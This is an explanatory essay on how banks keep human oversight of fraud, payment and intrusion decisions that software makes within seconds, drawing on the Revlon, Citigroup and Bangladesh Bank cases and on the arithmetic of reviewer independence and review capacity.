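# Human oversight of bank security decisions made at machine speed

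## The security decisions a bank makes and how fast each is made

A bank makes a security decision when it allows, holds, blocks, freezes, disconnects or changes something to prevent theft, crime or intrusion. For most of banking history, a person made the important decisions, and a second person had to agree to the riskiest. Software now makes many of them at machine speed, meaning the action takes effect before anyone could read the case and respond. Human oversight of these decisions includes anything people can still do about them, from setting in advance what the software may do to correcting its mistakes later. How much oversight is possible depends partly on the decision and how long it can wait.

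### One payment and one intrusion

A customer opens her bank's app and sends €2,000 to an account she has never paid before. Her bank has already made one security decision by accepting her login. Now it must release the transfer, hold it for someone to review, or block it. If it releases the money and the payee is a mule (someone whose account thieves use to pass stolen funds along), the mule's bank must decide whether to freeze that account before the money leaves again. Staff at either bank may also conclude that the pattern looks like money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds as ordinary funds) and report it to the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects such reports.

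The intrusion starts when an employee of the same bank types a password into a fake login page. An intruder then uses it to sign in as the employee. The bank can revoke the employee's access and disconnect the employee's computer from the network. Security staff call both steps containment because they limit how far the intruder can reach. If the intruder then exploits a flaw in the bank's software, the bank also needs to install an urgent repair (a patch) on every machine with the flaw, perhaps with less testing than usual.

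All of these actions can also cause damage. Freezing an account may leave a customer unable to pay rent, disconnecting a server may take down the payment system, and a hurried repair can break a working program.

### Scores and thresholds

Banks usually assess payments with a fraud score, a model's numerical estimate of how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. The model uses whatever data the bank can look up in time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs on Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank. Before a transfer, the payer's bank queries a central directory and gets back the type and age of the receiving account, its recent volume of payments, and any fraud markers that other institutions have attached to it.

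To act on scores, the bank has to choose thresholds, the scores at which the system changes its action. With two thresholds, the system approves payments that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to a person for review. Zeimarani and colleagues base their simulator on the same scheme. Wherever the bank puts the thresholds, it will make two kinds of mistake: false blocks, which stop legitimate payments or customers, and missed fraud, which is theft that the system let through. Lowering the thresholds reduces missed fraud but adds false blocks and reviews, and raising them does the reverse.

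A bank can estimate sensible thresholds with some arithmetic. Suppose a R$2,000 transfer has probability *p* of being fraudulent, and nobody can recover the money once it is sent.

- Releasing it costs *p* × 2,000 on average.
- Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *C* is the harm of stopping a legitimate customer. Zeimarani and colleagues assume R$50 plus 2% of the amount, so *C* is R$90 here.
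- Reviewing it costs, for the sake of illustration, R$9 in staff time and delay, with a reviewer who is always right (a generous assumption).

Releasing is cheaper than reviewing when *p* × R$2,000 is less than R$9, or *p* is below 0.45%. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − *p*) × R$90 is less than R$9, or *p* is above 90%. A person should review the cases in between. If reviewers become scarce and each review effectively costs R$45, the lower threshold rises to 2.25% and the upper one falls to 50%. Software then decides more cases alone at both ends, even though the model has not improved.

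Reviewers are scarce in practice because fraud is rare. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a design for detecting money laundering in euro instant payments, simulates about 1.56 million payments over 270 days, of which 2,995 are criminal. That is roughly 5,800 payments a day, 11 of them criminal. The design assumes staff can review 200 alerts a day. If they review all 200, at least 189 will be legitimate payments, even if the model catches every crime. The threshold that minimised expected cost was a score of about 0.0004, far below the "more likely than not" standard a layperson might expect. A real bank's numbers would differ from these simulated ones, but legitimate payments normally far outnumber criminal ones.

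### How long each decision can wait

People use "speed" for three different quantities, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about whether a person could take part in a decision.

Computing time is how long the model takes to produce its answer. Abolfadl's design allows 200 milliseconds for scoring, explanation and decision together, and 99 in 100 payments must meet that limit. Abolfadl chose the limit, which no rule requires. In the reported test, on a laptop processor, the system needed at most 7.97 milliseconds for 99 in 100 payments.

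The deadline is how soon the action must take effect, and it comes from outside the model. For euro instant payments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) sets it. The money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds at any hour of any day, and the payer must learn within ten seconds whether it did, according to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*. Abolfadl points out that banks can therefore no longer run money-laundering checks in bulk overnight, or recall a payment that turns out to be bad before it settles.

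The point of no return is when the effects become irreversible, or nearly so. An instant payment is a bank transfer that settles in seconds and that the sending bank cannot take back by itself, so that bank's point of no return is settlement. Pix handled 5.94 billion such transfers a month in 2025. The mule's bank has slightly longer to act. In a case that Zeimarani and colleagues take from the Brazilian central bank's training material, the first mules forwarded the money two to four minutes after it arrived, and R$863,000 passed through four layers of accounts in under five hours. After ten minutes, there would have been little left to freeze in those first accounts.

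After first gaining access, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move to another system in 2025, according to the annual threat report of the security company CrowdStrike (2026). CrowdStrike calls this period "breakout time" and reports a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), uses the 29-minute average to argue that defenders have much less time than before to detect an attack, decide and respond.

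That average covers profit-seeking intrusions in general rather than bank intrusions specifically, and it is measured from when the intruder gets in, not from when somebody notices. An analyst who receives the alert after 20 minutes therefore has nine minutes left in the average case. In the 27-second case, the intruder had moved on before anyone could have read an alert.

| Decision | How soon the action must take effect | When the effects become hard to undo | Source of the figures |
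|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access at login | Seconds, while the user waits | When the user, or an impostor, first acts inside | General practice |
| Release, hold or block a euro instant payment | Ten seconds to reach the recipient; one design budgets 200 milliseconds for the check | At settlement, within the same ten seconds | European Parliament; Abolfadl |
| Release, hold or block a Pix transfer | Before settlement, which takes seconds once the bank releases it | At settlement | Zeimarani and colleagues |
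| Freeze a mule's account | Before the money moves on | Two to four minutes after arrival in one Brazilian case | Zeimarani and colleagues |
| Revoke access or disconnect a computer | Before the intruder reaches another system | 29 minutes after entry on average in 2025; 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| Install an urgent software repair | Before attackers exploit the flaw; no single figure, but the time is shrinking | When an attacker gets in through the flaw | Crisanto and colleagues |
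| Report suspected money laundering | Long enough for an investigator to verify the grounds | Not tied to the settlement of one payment | Abolfadl |

Only the deadline and the point after which the action can't be undone limit human review. When Abolfadl's system has finished with a euro payment, more than 9.9 of the ten seconds remain, but a fraud analyst can't open a case, ring the customer and reach a view in that time. A faster model would add at most eight milliseconds. The same model may flag an account for money laundering just as quickly, but the laundering report has to state grounds that a human investigator can verify, and the investigator has time to do so. The fact that an AI decides in milliseconds is therefore not by itself a reason to leave people out.

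When a decision becomes irreversible also depends on which action the bank picks. Releasing an instant payment is final, but the bank can lift a hold. Brazilian rules let the paying bank hold a suspicious Pix transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, so a person could make a decision that would otherwise have to be made in seconds. Similarly, a bank that disconnects a computer to contain an attack can reconnect it later, but it cannot recall copied data. Even a reversible action can do lasting harm, such as when a customer's house purchase falls through during a hold.

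### What is automatic already, and what agents add

Routine logins and ordinary payments go through without human review because there are too many for people to check. Banks differ in how they handle doubtful cases. Between May and August 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI to detect fraud. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), their fraud models run in real time and raise alerts that specialist investigators follow up. All the banks kept people involved at some stage. At some banks, a person made the final decision, while at others people became involved only afterwards, for example when a client complained.

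The ECB classes both arrangements as "human in the loop". Strictly, the term means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, which staff who handle complaints do not do. Banks interpreted the term differently, and for credit decisions some took it to mean only explaining the outcome to customers who asked.

In *AI's impact on banking*, the supervisors' article on the same workshops, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) add that banks aim for more human validation where the risk is higher, and that AI cuts the number of manual reviews. Both can be true if reviewers see fewer but riskier cases. However, the banks were describing their own practices, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks.

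An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools. A fraud model scores a payment, and a prewritten rule turns the score into an action. Given a suspicious payment, an agent could look up the payee, compare the customer's past transfers, draft a money-laundering report and, if it had permission, freeze the account. The payment deadline would still be ten seconds, but agents could do at machine speed the slower work that has so far waited for people, such as investigating an alert or deciding how to contain an intruder.

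So far banks seem to be holding back from this. The most detailed recent count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator of firms' conduct. It drew answers from 196 firms, insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and 105 of them completed the full version with its questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

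| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Agents that support a person's decision | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy and little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Productivity tools and coding assistants were the most common kinds. For starting payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers, at most 9% of firms had a use in place or planned one within the coming year.

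CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The gap between 93% and 2% is probably mostly a matter of definition, since an agent that acts within fixed rules can count as autonomous without being *broadly* autonomous. Banks' use of agents is fairly clearly rising. In Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), a tally of announcements by 50 large banks, agents made up 31% of the new AI uses in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% in the quarter before. Banks announce more than they have put into practice, and most of these uses were in product and service operations, not security.

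DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms in the UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of the systems they already used, and only about half reviewed them periodically.

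## How banks split a decision among several people

Long before software scored payments, banks protected large ones by not letting any employee send one alone. The rules for this have similar names, but some split the handling of a single payment between two people, some split a whole process, and some separate the people who run a system from the people who judge it. The most widely shared description of these rules comes from the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards.

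### The checks on one large payment

Suppose a manufacturer tells its bank to pay €40 million to a new supplier. (The bank is imaginary, and real ones draw the lines in different places.)

An operations clerk types a payment into the bank's system, and a colleague compares the entry with the customer's instruction before approving it. Under this arrangement, which banks call maker-checker, one person prepares an action and a different person must approve it. The checker is a human in the loop in the strict sense.

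Approval limits by rank set the largest amount that each grade of staff may authorise. For example, if an employee may only approve payments up to €10 million, a larger payment also needs approval from the head of the department. Maker-checker requires two different people, who may be equal in rank, whereas an approval limit requires someone senior enough.

Under dual control, two employees must log in to the release system together before the payment can leave for another bank. The Basel Committee, in *Operational risk* (2026), defines dual control as a process in which at least two separate parties, "usually persons", must act together to guard something sensitive. The word "usually" leaves room for a party that isn't a person, such as a program. The definition is also broad enough to include maker-checker, but bank staff often keep the term for cases like a vault with two keys, where nothing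 can happen until both people act.

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person controls all its steps. At this bank, the clerk who enters payments can't add or change the supplier's account details, and another team later reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's books with the money that moved. With maker-checker alone, one clerk might be able to create a payee, enter a payment to it and then adjust the books, leaving a single hurried checker as the only obstacle to theft. The Basel Committee warns that giving one person conflicting duties like these can let them conceal losses and errors. It also recommends that staff take at least two consecutive weeks of leave, which gives a stand-in time to notice a fraud that needs daily attention to stay hidden.

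Two more checks took place before the customer's instruction arrived. A few months earlier the bank had installed a new payment screen, and it needed change approval, meaning that others had to assess the alteration and agree to it before anyone used it. Under the Basel guidelines, the department that wants a change assesses the risks, and the risk control staff challenge that assessment and follow the change after launch. (Urgent security repairs put this procedure under strain.)

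The bank also uses a model to give the payment a fraud score. Before the bank relied on that model, specialists who had not built it tested it, a step called independent model validation. Validation is narrower and more technical than change approval, in which the bank decides whether to put something into use. The specialists establish how reliable the model's output is and in what conditions the model stops working.

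The three lines of defence are a way of organising the bank and don't add three more approvals to a payment. The payments department is the first line. It runs the daily checks and is accountable for the risk. Risk control is the second line. Its staff assess the department's risks independently and might argue that €10 million is too high a limit for a checker. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. An auditor might pick out the €40 million payment six months later and ask for evidence that the checker saw the customer's instruction.

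Auditors can do this credibly only if they do not judge their own work, so the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) bars them from designing or operating the bank's controls. It also gives them access to all of the bank's records. If a small bank cannot afford a separate risk control department, the committee accepts separation of duties and independent review instead.

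### The American guidance on models has changed

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, was the standard American text on model validation until 2026. On 17 April of that year, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists the other documents the regulators withdrew that day, including a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance.

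The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. Banks should still generally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank can't wait, the regulators suggest limiting what the model may do or watching it more closely until it is validated.

The 2026 version is looser than SR 11-7 about validators' independence. SR 11-7 said that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result. The new version says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could reasonably read that as permission to place validators closer to developers in the organization, as long as the validators remain objective.

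The guidance is also limited in force and scope. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers statistical models and conventional AI, including typical fraud models, but not generative AI or AI agents.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled that gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers AI in payments and fraud detection, among other uses, and suggests that controls could increase with the harm a failure would cause rather than with technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. However,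 Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners and not a new set of expectations for banks, so neither document requires an American bank to have independent specialists validate an AI agent before the agent acts on a payment.

### What a second person contributes

It is natural to think of a checker as someone who looks for mistakes. That is only one of at least seven things the traditional checks do:

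- **Catching error.** Someone who did not type the payment may notice a wrong amount or account number.
- **Preventing one person from acting alone.** A dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and an outside thief needs a second set of credentials.
- **Deterring fraud.** Employees who expect a colleague or an auditor to look are less likely to try anything.
- **Creating delay.** While a payment waits for approval, the customer may ring to cancel it, or news of a fraud may arrive.
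- **Bringing in outside knowledge.** The second person may know something that is not in the file, for example that this customer never pays private individuals.
- **Fixing responsibility.** An approval attaches a named person to the decision, and in some countries senior managers are personally liable for failures in their area.
- **Leaving a record.** Investigators can later see who approved what, and when.

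A check can do some of these jobs while failing at others. A checker who approves everything without reading it catches no errors, but a thief on the staff still needs her approval to send money, and that approval leaves a record. Reconciliation can find an error very reliably but can't prevent it, because it happens after the payment has gone through.

### Why independence matters

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors. How many get past both? The probability is

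*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two reviewers each have a 10% miss rate and their misses are independent, their combined miss rate is 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss exactly the same cases, the combined rate stays at 10%, and the bank pays a second salary without reducing errors.

Most real pairs probably fall in between, even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everybody to spot. Of 1,000 wrong payments, for example, 900 might be easy to spot and 100 hard. If each reviewer misses 2% of the easy ones (18) and 82% of the hard ones (82), each still misses 100, or 10%. Almost none of the easy errors get past both reviewers, but about 67 of the hard ones do.

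| How the reviewers' misses are related | Errors that pass two reviewers, out of 1,000 | Errors that pass three reviewers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 |
| 100 of the errors are hard for everybody | 68 | 55 |
| All reviewers miss the same cases | 100 | 100 |

A third reviewer catches nine-tenths of the errors the first two missed if reviewers' misses are independent, but only about a fifth if some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Each added reviewer also wrongly blocks some legitimate payments. If each blocks 2% of them, two independent reviewers will together block nearly 4%.

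Reviewers can have separate reporting lines and still not be independent in this sense. A separate reporting line protects a reviewer from pressure by the people whose work she checks, but the same misleading screen could still fool both of them, or they could have learned the same mistake in training. Routine work can also dull auditors' critical judgement, so the Basel Committee recommends moving them between tasks from time to time. Reviewers may relax, too, because they know that somebody else is checking, much as people can accept a machine's recommendation too readily (automation bias).

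### Revlon: three people with the same belief

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon on behalf of a group of lenders. It meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent the lenders more than $900 million of its own money, which covered the entire outstanding principal, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022).

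Three people approved the transaction under a procedure that Citibank called "six-eye" approval. According to the trial court's findings, one employee of a contractor entered the payment, another checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. The loan software treated the transaction as a repayment of the whole loan, so to keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to direct it to an internal account in three separate fields. They filled in only one, and all three people believed that this was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not how much. Because they expected an interest payment to go out, the warning gave them no reason to stop.

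Three reviewers who each miss 10% of errors should together miss only one in 1,000, provided their mistakes are independent. At Citibank, all three people applied the same mistaken rule, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection. A fourth person with the same belief would very likely have approved the payment too. Someone who knew the software better might have caught the error, and a final screen showing the total about to leave the bank might have helped the reviewers catch it.

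The payment was also hard to undo. According to the law firm Choate, lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million. The trial court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep the money. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, a little over two years after the payment.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion: different evidence

In April 2024, Citigroup was still under orders from regulators to repair its controls after Revlon when it made a larger mistake. The *Financial Times* obtained an internal account of it, and *The Irish Times* carried the report as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

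In mid-March, an automatic sanctions check blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. A second employee checked the entry and also missed the error, and it went through at the start of business the next day. The bank credited the account with $81 trillion, many times the value of everything it owned.

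A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after it posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. The third employee seems to have caught it because they saw different evidence. The first two worked from the payment entry, while the third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, where an extra $81 trillion was visible regardless of the strange entry screen. In terms of the earlier calculation, the third employee's chance of missing the error depended much less on whether the others had missed it.

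The case also shows the limits of delay. The entry waited overnight, far longer than anyone needed to spot the zeros, but nobody checked it again in that time. Ninety minutes was soon enough only because the money had moved between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, and it would have been much too late for an instant payment. No money left the bank, and Citigroup says its controls would have stopped any from leaving.

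A program that rejected absurd amounts would have stopped the credit immediately. But the employees were involved because the normal, mostly automatic process had failed, and they had to take over with a tool they hardly knew. Banks that plan to rely on staff when automation fails should expect the same difficulty unless the staff practise.

According to an internal report, Citigroup processed an amount that was wrong by $1 billion or more ten times in 2024, but was able to recover the money. There were 13 such cases the year before. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the Financial Times that near misses of this size were unusual among American banks.

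### Bangladesh Bank: a deliberate attack

Both Citi errors were accidents, but in February 2016 intruders tried to defeat the traditional checks. They broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and obtained the credentials of an employee who operated its connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment orders. They then ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account, to make 35 payments totaling $951 million. Das and Spicer reconstructed what followed in a 2016 investigation for Reuters.

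The orders carried valid authentication, so to New York they looked as if Bangladesh Bank's own staff had approved them. This is a basic weakness of maker-checker and dual control. They depend on the bank knowing who is at the keyboard, and an intruder with the right credentials can stand in for the people who are supposed to agree. (A panel that the Bangladeshi government appointed suspected some help from inside, but gave no details.)

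The New York Fed rejected all 35 orders at first because each lacked the name of the next bank in the payment chain. The thieves added the missing details and resent the orders. This time five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically. Staff held back the other 30, worth $850 million.

Someone who knew the account would have had good reason to suspect all 35 payment orders. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent fewer than two orders per working day, and none had been for an individual. These 35 arrived in about four hours, and most were for individuals. But the automatic checks covered format and authentication, and the New York Fed usually looked for unusual patterns only the day after a request. About ten people processed the payments, and they could find up to 100 requests waiting in the morning.

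Accounts differ on why staff stopped the 30 orders. Das and Spicer mainly credit the word "Jupiter", which appeared in the address of a Philippine bank due to receive the money and was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "total fluke". The New York Fed said it had flagged the orders for sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent, Fortune (2016) reported that June. A Bangladesh Bank document quoted in American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* attributes the block to missing details about the recipients. In all three accounts, staff were looking for something other than theft when they stopped the money.

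Four of the five payments that had already gone out also contained the word "Jupiter", but staff didn't ask about them until the next day. The fifth, for $20 million, was going to a charity in Sri Lanka through Deutsche Bank, which noticed that the thieves had written "fandation" for "foundation". Deutsche Bank asked Bangladesh Bank about the payment, and Bangladesh Bank stopped it (Fortune, 2016).

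People therefore stopped or recovered 31 of the 35 payments and about 91% of the money. The other $81 million reached four accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

The New York staff's hold on the 30 orders kept the money in the account while they found out more, but they had much less success questioning the customer. They sent a first query on Thursday evening, when it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka and the weekend had begun. The thieves had also disabled the printer that produced Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT messages. Staff there didn't read the queries until Saturday, then emailed and telephoned New York on contacts that nobody monitored at weekends. The Fed didn't tell them that it had alerted the other banks until Monday evening in New York. A hold gives people time to ask a question, but they also need a way to reach someone who can answer it, preferably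 through a channel that the thief doesn't control.

Establishing who was responsible has gone worst of all. Bangladesh Bank's governor resigned within weeks, and the two central banks blamed each other. More than ten years later, in November 2026, the investigation report in the Bangladeshi case was postponed for the hundredth time, according to a headline from the news outlet bdnews24.com (2026).

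### The record that automation has to beat

We can't estimate from these three cases how often human checks fail. They became known because the sums were enormous, whereas a checker correcting a wrong digit doesn't make the news. Most failures are hidden too. As The Irish Times notes, American banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures. The 10% miss rate used above is an illustration, and a given team's true rate could be much lower or much higher.

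The cases show that two or three approvals do not guarantee that an error will be caught, even one as large as $81 trillion. It is fairer to compare an automated check with what the bank's actual staff catch, on the same kinds of payment and with the time and tools they have, than with a perfectly attentive reviewer, whom no bank employs. The Basel Committee considers automated processes less prone to error than manual ones, but warns that they bring risks of their own. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it doesn't establish whether a particular system makes fewer errors than the staff.

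A program also has to be compared with the whole team, not with one reviewer. Suppose it misses 3% of errors, while each of the two reviewers in the example misses 10%. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the pair misses only 1%, so the program misses three times as many errors as they do. But if some errors are hard for everybody and the pair misses 6.8%, the program misses fewer than half as many. A bank needs to measure how often its reviewers miss the same error before it can say whether replacing them would make payments safer.

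## What is lost when no person reviews the decision

If a bank has ten seconds to complete a payment and a person needs several minutes to check it, the person can't check it first. Set out in full, the argument has four premises, and some are firmer than others:

1. A prior check must finish before the action takes effect.
2. A person needs minutes to check a case.
3. Some security decisions must take effect within seconds.
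4. Nobody can undo some of those decisions afterwards.

So no person can check each of those decisions in time. This would be true even if the decisions could be reversed, but because they can't be, no one can put mistakes right by checking later.

### Testing the premises

Banks can make some checks on customers before any payment begins. They used to compare the payer and payee of each euro transfer with lists of people whose assets EU law freezes. Most of the transfers they flagged were innocent. According to the preamble of the European Union's instant payments regulation, banks could not verify flagged instant transfers within the time limit, so they rejected them. The regulation now forbids that comparison during an instant transfer and makes banks screen their customers at least once a day instead. Staff can then look into a match while no payment is waiting. This works for facts about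 a customer, such as being on a list, but not for facts about one payment, such as whether a thief on the telephone is telling the customer what to type.

There is little evidence on how long a person needs to review a case. Zeimarani and colleagues assume a median of six minutes in their simulator because they know of no public source for the figure. The best measurements come from card purchases at an online retailer. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, gave real transactions to three professional fraud analysts. The analysts averaged 79 seconds a case with the transaction data alone and 51 seconds when they also saw the model's fraud score. Those averages include an assumed ten minutes for each case passed to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. Without that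 allowance, an analyst spent roughly 40 seconds looking at the screen, and caught just under half of the fraud. These cases were harder than usual because they were ones the model was unsure about. "Minutes" is therefore too long an estimate for a review on screen and about right for a telephone call, but both take longer than ten seconds.

Lawmakers chose the ten-second limit, and some laws give banks longer when they suspect fraud. Most of the people who wait under a longer deadline will be honest, so lawmakers should weigh that delay against the benefit of giving banks more time.

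A freeze can do lasting harm even if the bank can technically reverse it, as it did to people on unemployment benefits when Bank of America wrongly froze their accounts during the pandemic. So a bank also can't avoid the problem by always choosing reversible actions.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that, as long as the deadline is a few seconds, nobody can examine an individual payment before it is sent. People can still decide beforehand what the software should do, and they can change the deadline.

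### Enough time but too many cases

Even with a longer deadline, a bank's review capacity, the number of cases its staff can examine in a given time, may be too small. Suppose a very large bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent, and its software flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

- Fraudulent payments: 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000, of which the software flags 900.
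- Legitimate payments: 9,999,000, of which it flags about 10,000.
- Total alerts: about 10,900, of which roughly one in twelve is fraud.
- Staff time at five minutes an alert: 10,900 × 5 ÷ 60, or about 910 hours a day.

These inputs are invented, but the share of real fraud is plausible. An opinion article in American Banker cites a survey of mid-size American banks in which 8.9% of monitoring alerts warranted investigation and 2.8% remained suspicious afterwards.

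The five minutes matter a great deal. A higher figure comes from money-laundering work, for which the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published an estimate in 2020. As the law firm Sidley (2020) summarises it, financial institutions needed about 1.8 million hours to evaluate 5.56 million cases, or about 20 minutes each. Applying the different times to the same 10,900 alerts gives very different staffing needs:

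| Time per alert | Basis | Staff hours a day | Analysts, at seven hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 seconds | Measured on card purchases by Amarasinghe and colleagues | 155 | 22 |
| 5 minutes | Illustration | 910 | 130 |
| 20 minutes | Estimate for money-laundering cases, from Sidley | 3,630 | 520 |

A bank of that size could probably afford the 130 analysts needed to review its alerts. It could not afford the roughly 119,000 needed to review every payment at five minutes each. Most of the cost of reviewing alerts comes from false ones, which take up about 830 of the 910 hours.

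If the software has already stopped all 10,900 payments, the analysts can only decide which ones to release, so their review doesn't stop any more fraud. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that an analyst refuses 55% of the fraudulent payments in which a thief has manipulated the customer, and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate ones. If all 900 frauds were of that kind, analysts would release about 9,700 legitimate payments and 405 fraudulent ones. Nobody has measured those rates in a real bank. Still, they suggest that honest customers are the main losers when a bank drops the review and blocks every flagged payment.

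A large volume of cases can burden a bank even when the deadline is generous, as it is for money-laundering reports. According to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), an American bank generally has 30 days from first detecting suspicious activity to report it. FinCEN estimated 20 minutes to evaluate a case and an average of 25 more to document why a case did not merit a report. It also acknowledged that it lacked the data to estimate the burden of some steps, so the full burden is probably higher.

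### Attack and defence at machine speed

When an intruder is inside a bank's network, the time the bank has to respond depends on how fast the intruder moves, not on a deadline set by lawmakers. In the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that attack and defence at machine speed can outpace human response. In their account, the main danger is that AI finds flaws faster and exploits them against more targets, rather than that it will invent new kinds of attack. Banks share cloud services, operating systems and software libraries, so one flaw can expose many of them within the same short period. They cite CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time and a marked fall in the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. They conclude that banks need defences that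 also work at machine speed, together with strong human oversight.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that a full automated attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. If attacks become that cheap, security staff can also expect more alerts, and the arithmetic for payments applies to alerts too. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, but they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

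The IMF has better evidence on how fast attackers move than on how fast defenders do. The average intrusion may still leave an analyst time to act, so the argument is strongest for the fastest intrusions and for many attacks at once. Banks can also give people more time by dividing their networks, as the IMF staff recommend, so that an intruder who takes over one machine can't easily reach the rest. A hold on a payment gains time in much the same way. The staff say less about what people should do while an automatic defence is running, as most of the oversight they describe is preparation.

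### What happens to each part of the check

Automation affects each of a second person's seven functions differently.

| What the check did | When software decides alone | Basis for this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Catching error | Improves for errors the designers foresaw; weakens for others | Documented cases and small experiments |
| Preventing one person from acting alone | Weakens, because whoever can change a rule changes thousands of decisions | Reasoning, with laboratory evidence on refusal |
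| Deterring fraud | Probably keeps it, since every payment faces a check, though thieves can probe for the threshold | Conjecture |
| Creating delay | Removes it, unless the bank adds a hold | Follows from how the system works |
| Bringing in outside knowledge | Removes what is not in the data; improves the use of what is | Indirect evidence |
| Fixing responsibility | Weakens, because a named person approved the system but not the payment | Reasoning |
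| Leaving a record | Improves, if the bank stores the inputs and the rule that applied | Reasoning |

Software can score every payment before it leaves, at any hour, whereas the New York Fed's checks in the Bangladesh Bank theft came the next day. In the example above, software flags 900 of the 1,000 frauds. If the payments are instant and the bank switches the software off, all 1,000 will settle before an analyst opens the first case. For an instant payment, the realistic alternative to an automatic check is usually no check, so it would be misleading to count every automatic decision as a loss of human judgement.

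A fixed rule also gives the same answer to the same case, which people often don't. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same retailer, in which three analysts judged some of the same transactions. Any two of them agreed about 77% of the time when they saw only the data, and 63% when they also saw the fraud score. They shared only a couple of dozen cases in each condition, all of them doubtful, so a bank shouldn't read much into the exact figures. But customers can fairly complain if the decision on their payment depends on which analyst reviews it.

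### One mistake, every customer

Software that applies rules consistently also applies a wrong rule to everyone. Starling, a British digital bank, used software to compare its customers with the UK's list of people under financial sanctions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024) found that from July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting made the software check individual customers against only the 39 people on the list with British citizenship or residence, out of 3,088. Over roughly the same years, according to the FCA, Starling grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million, so a single error came to affect the screening of millions of people.

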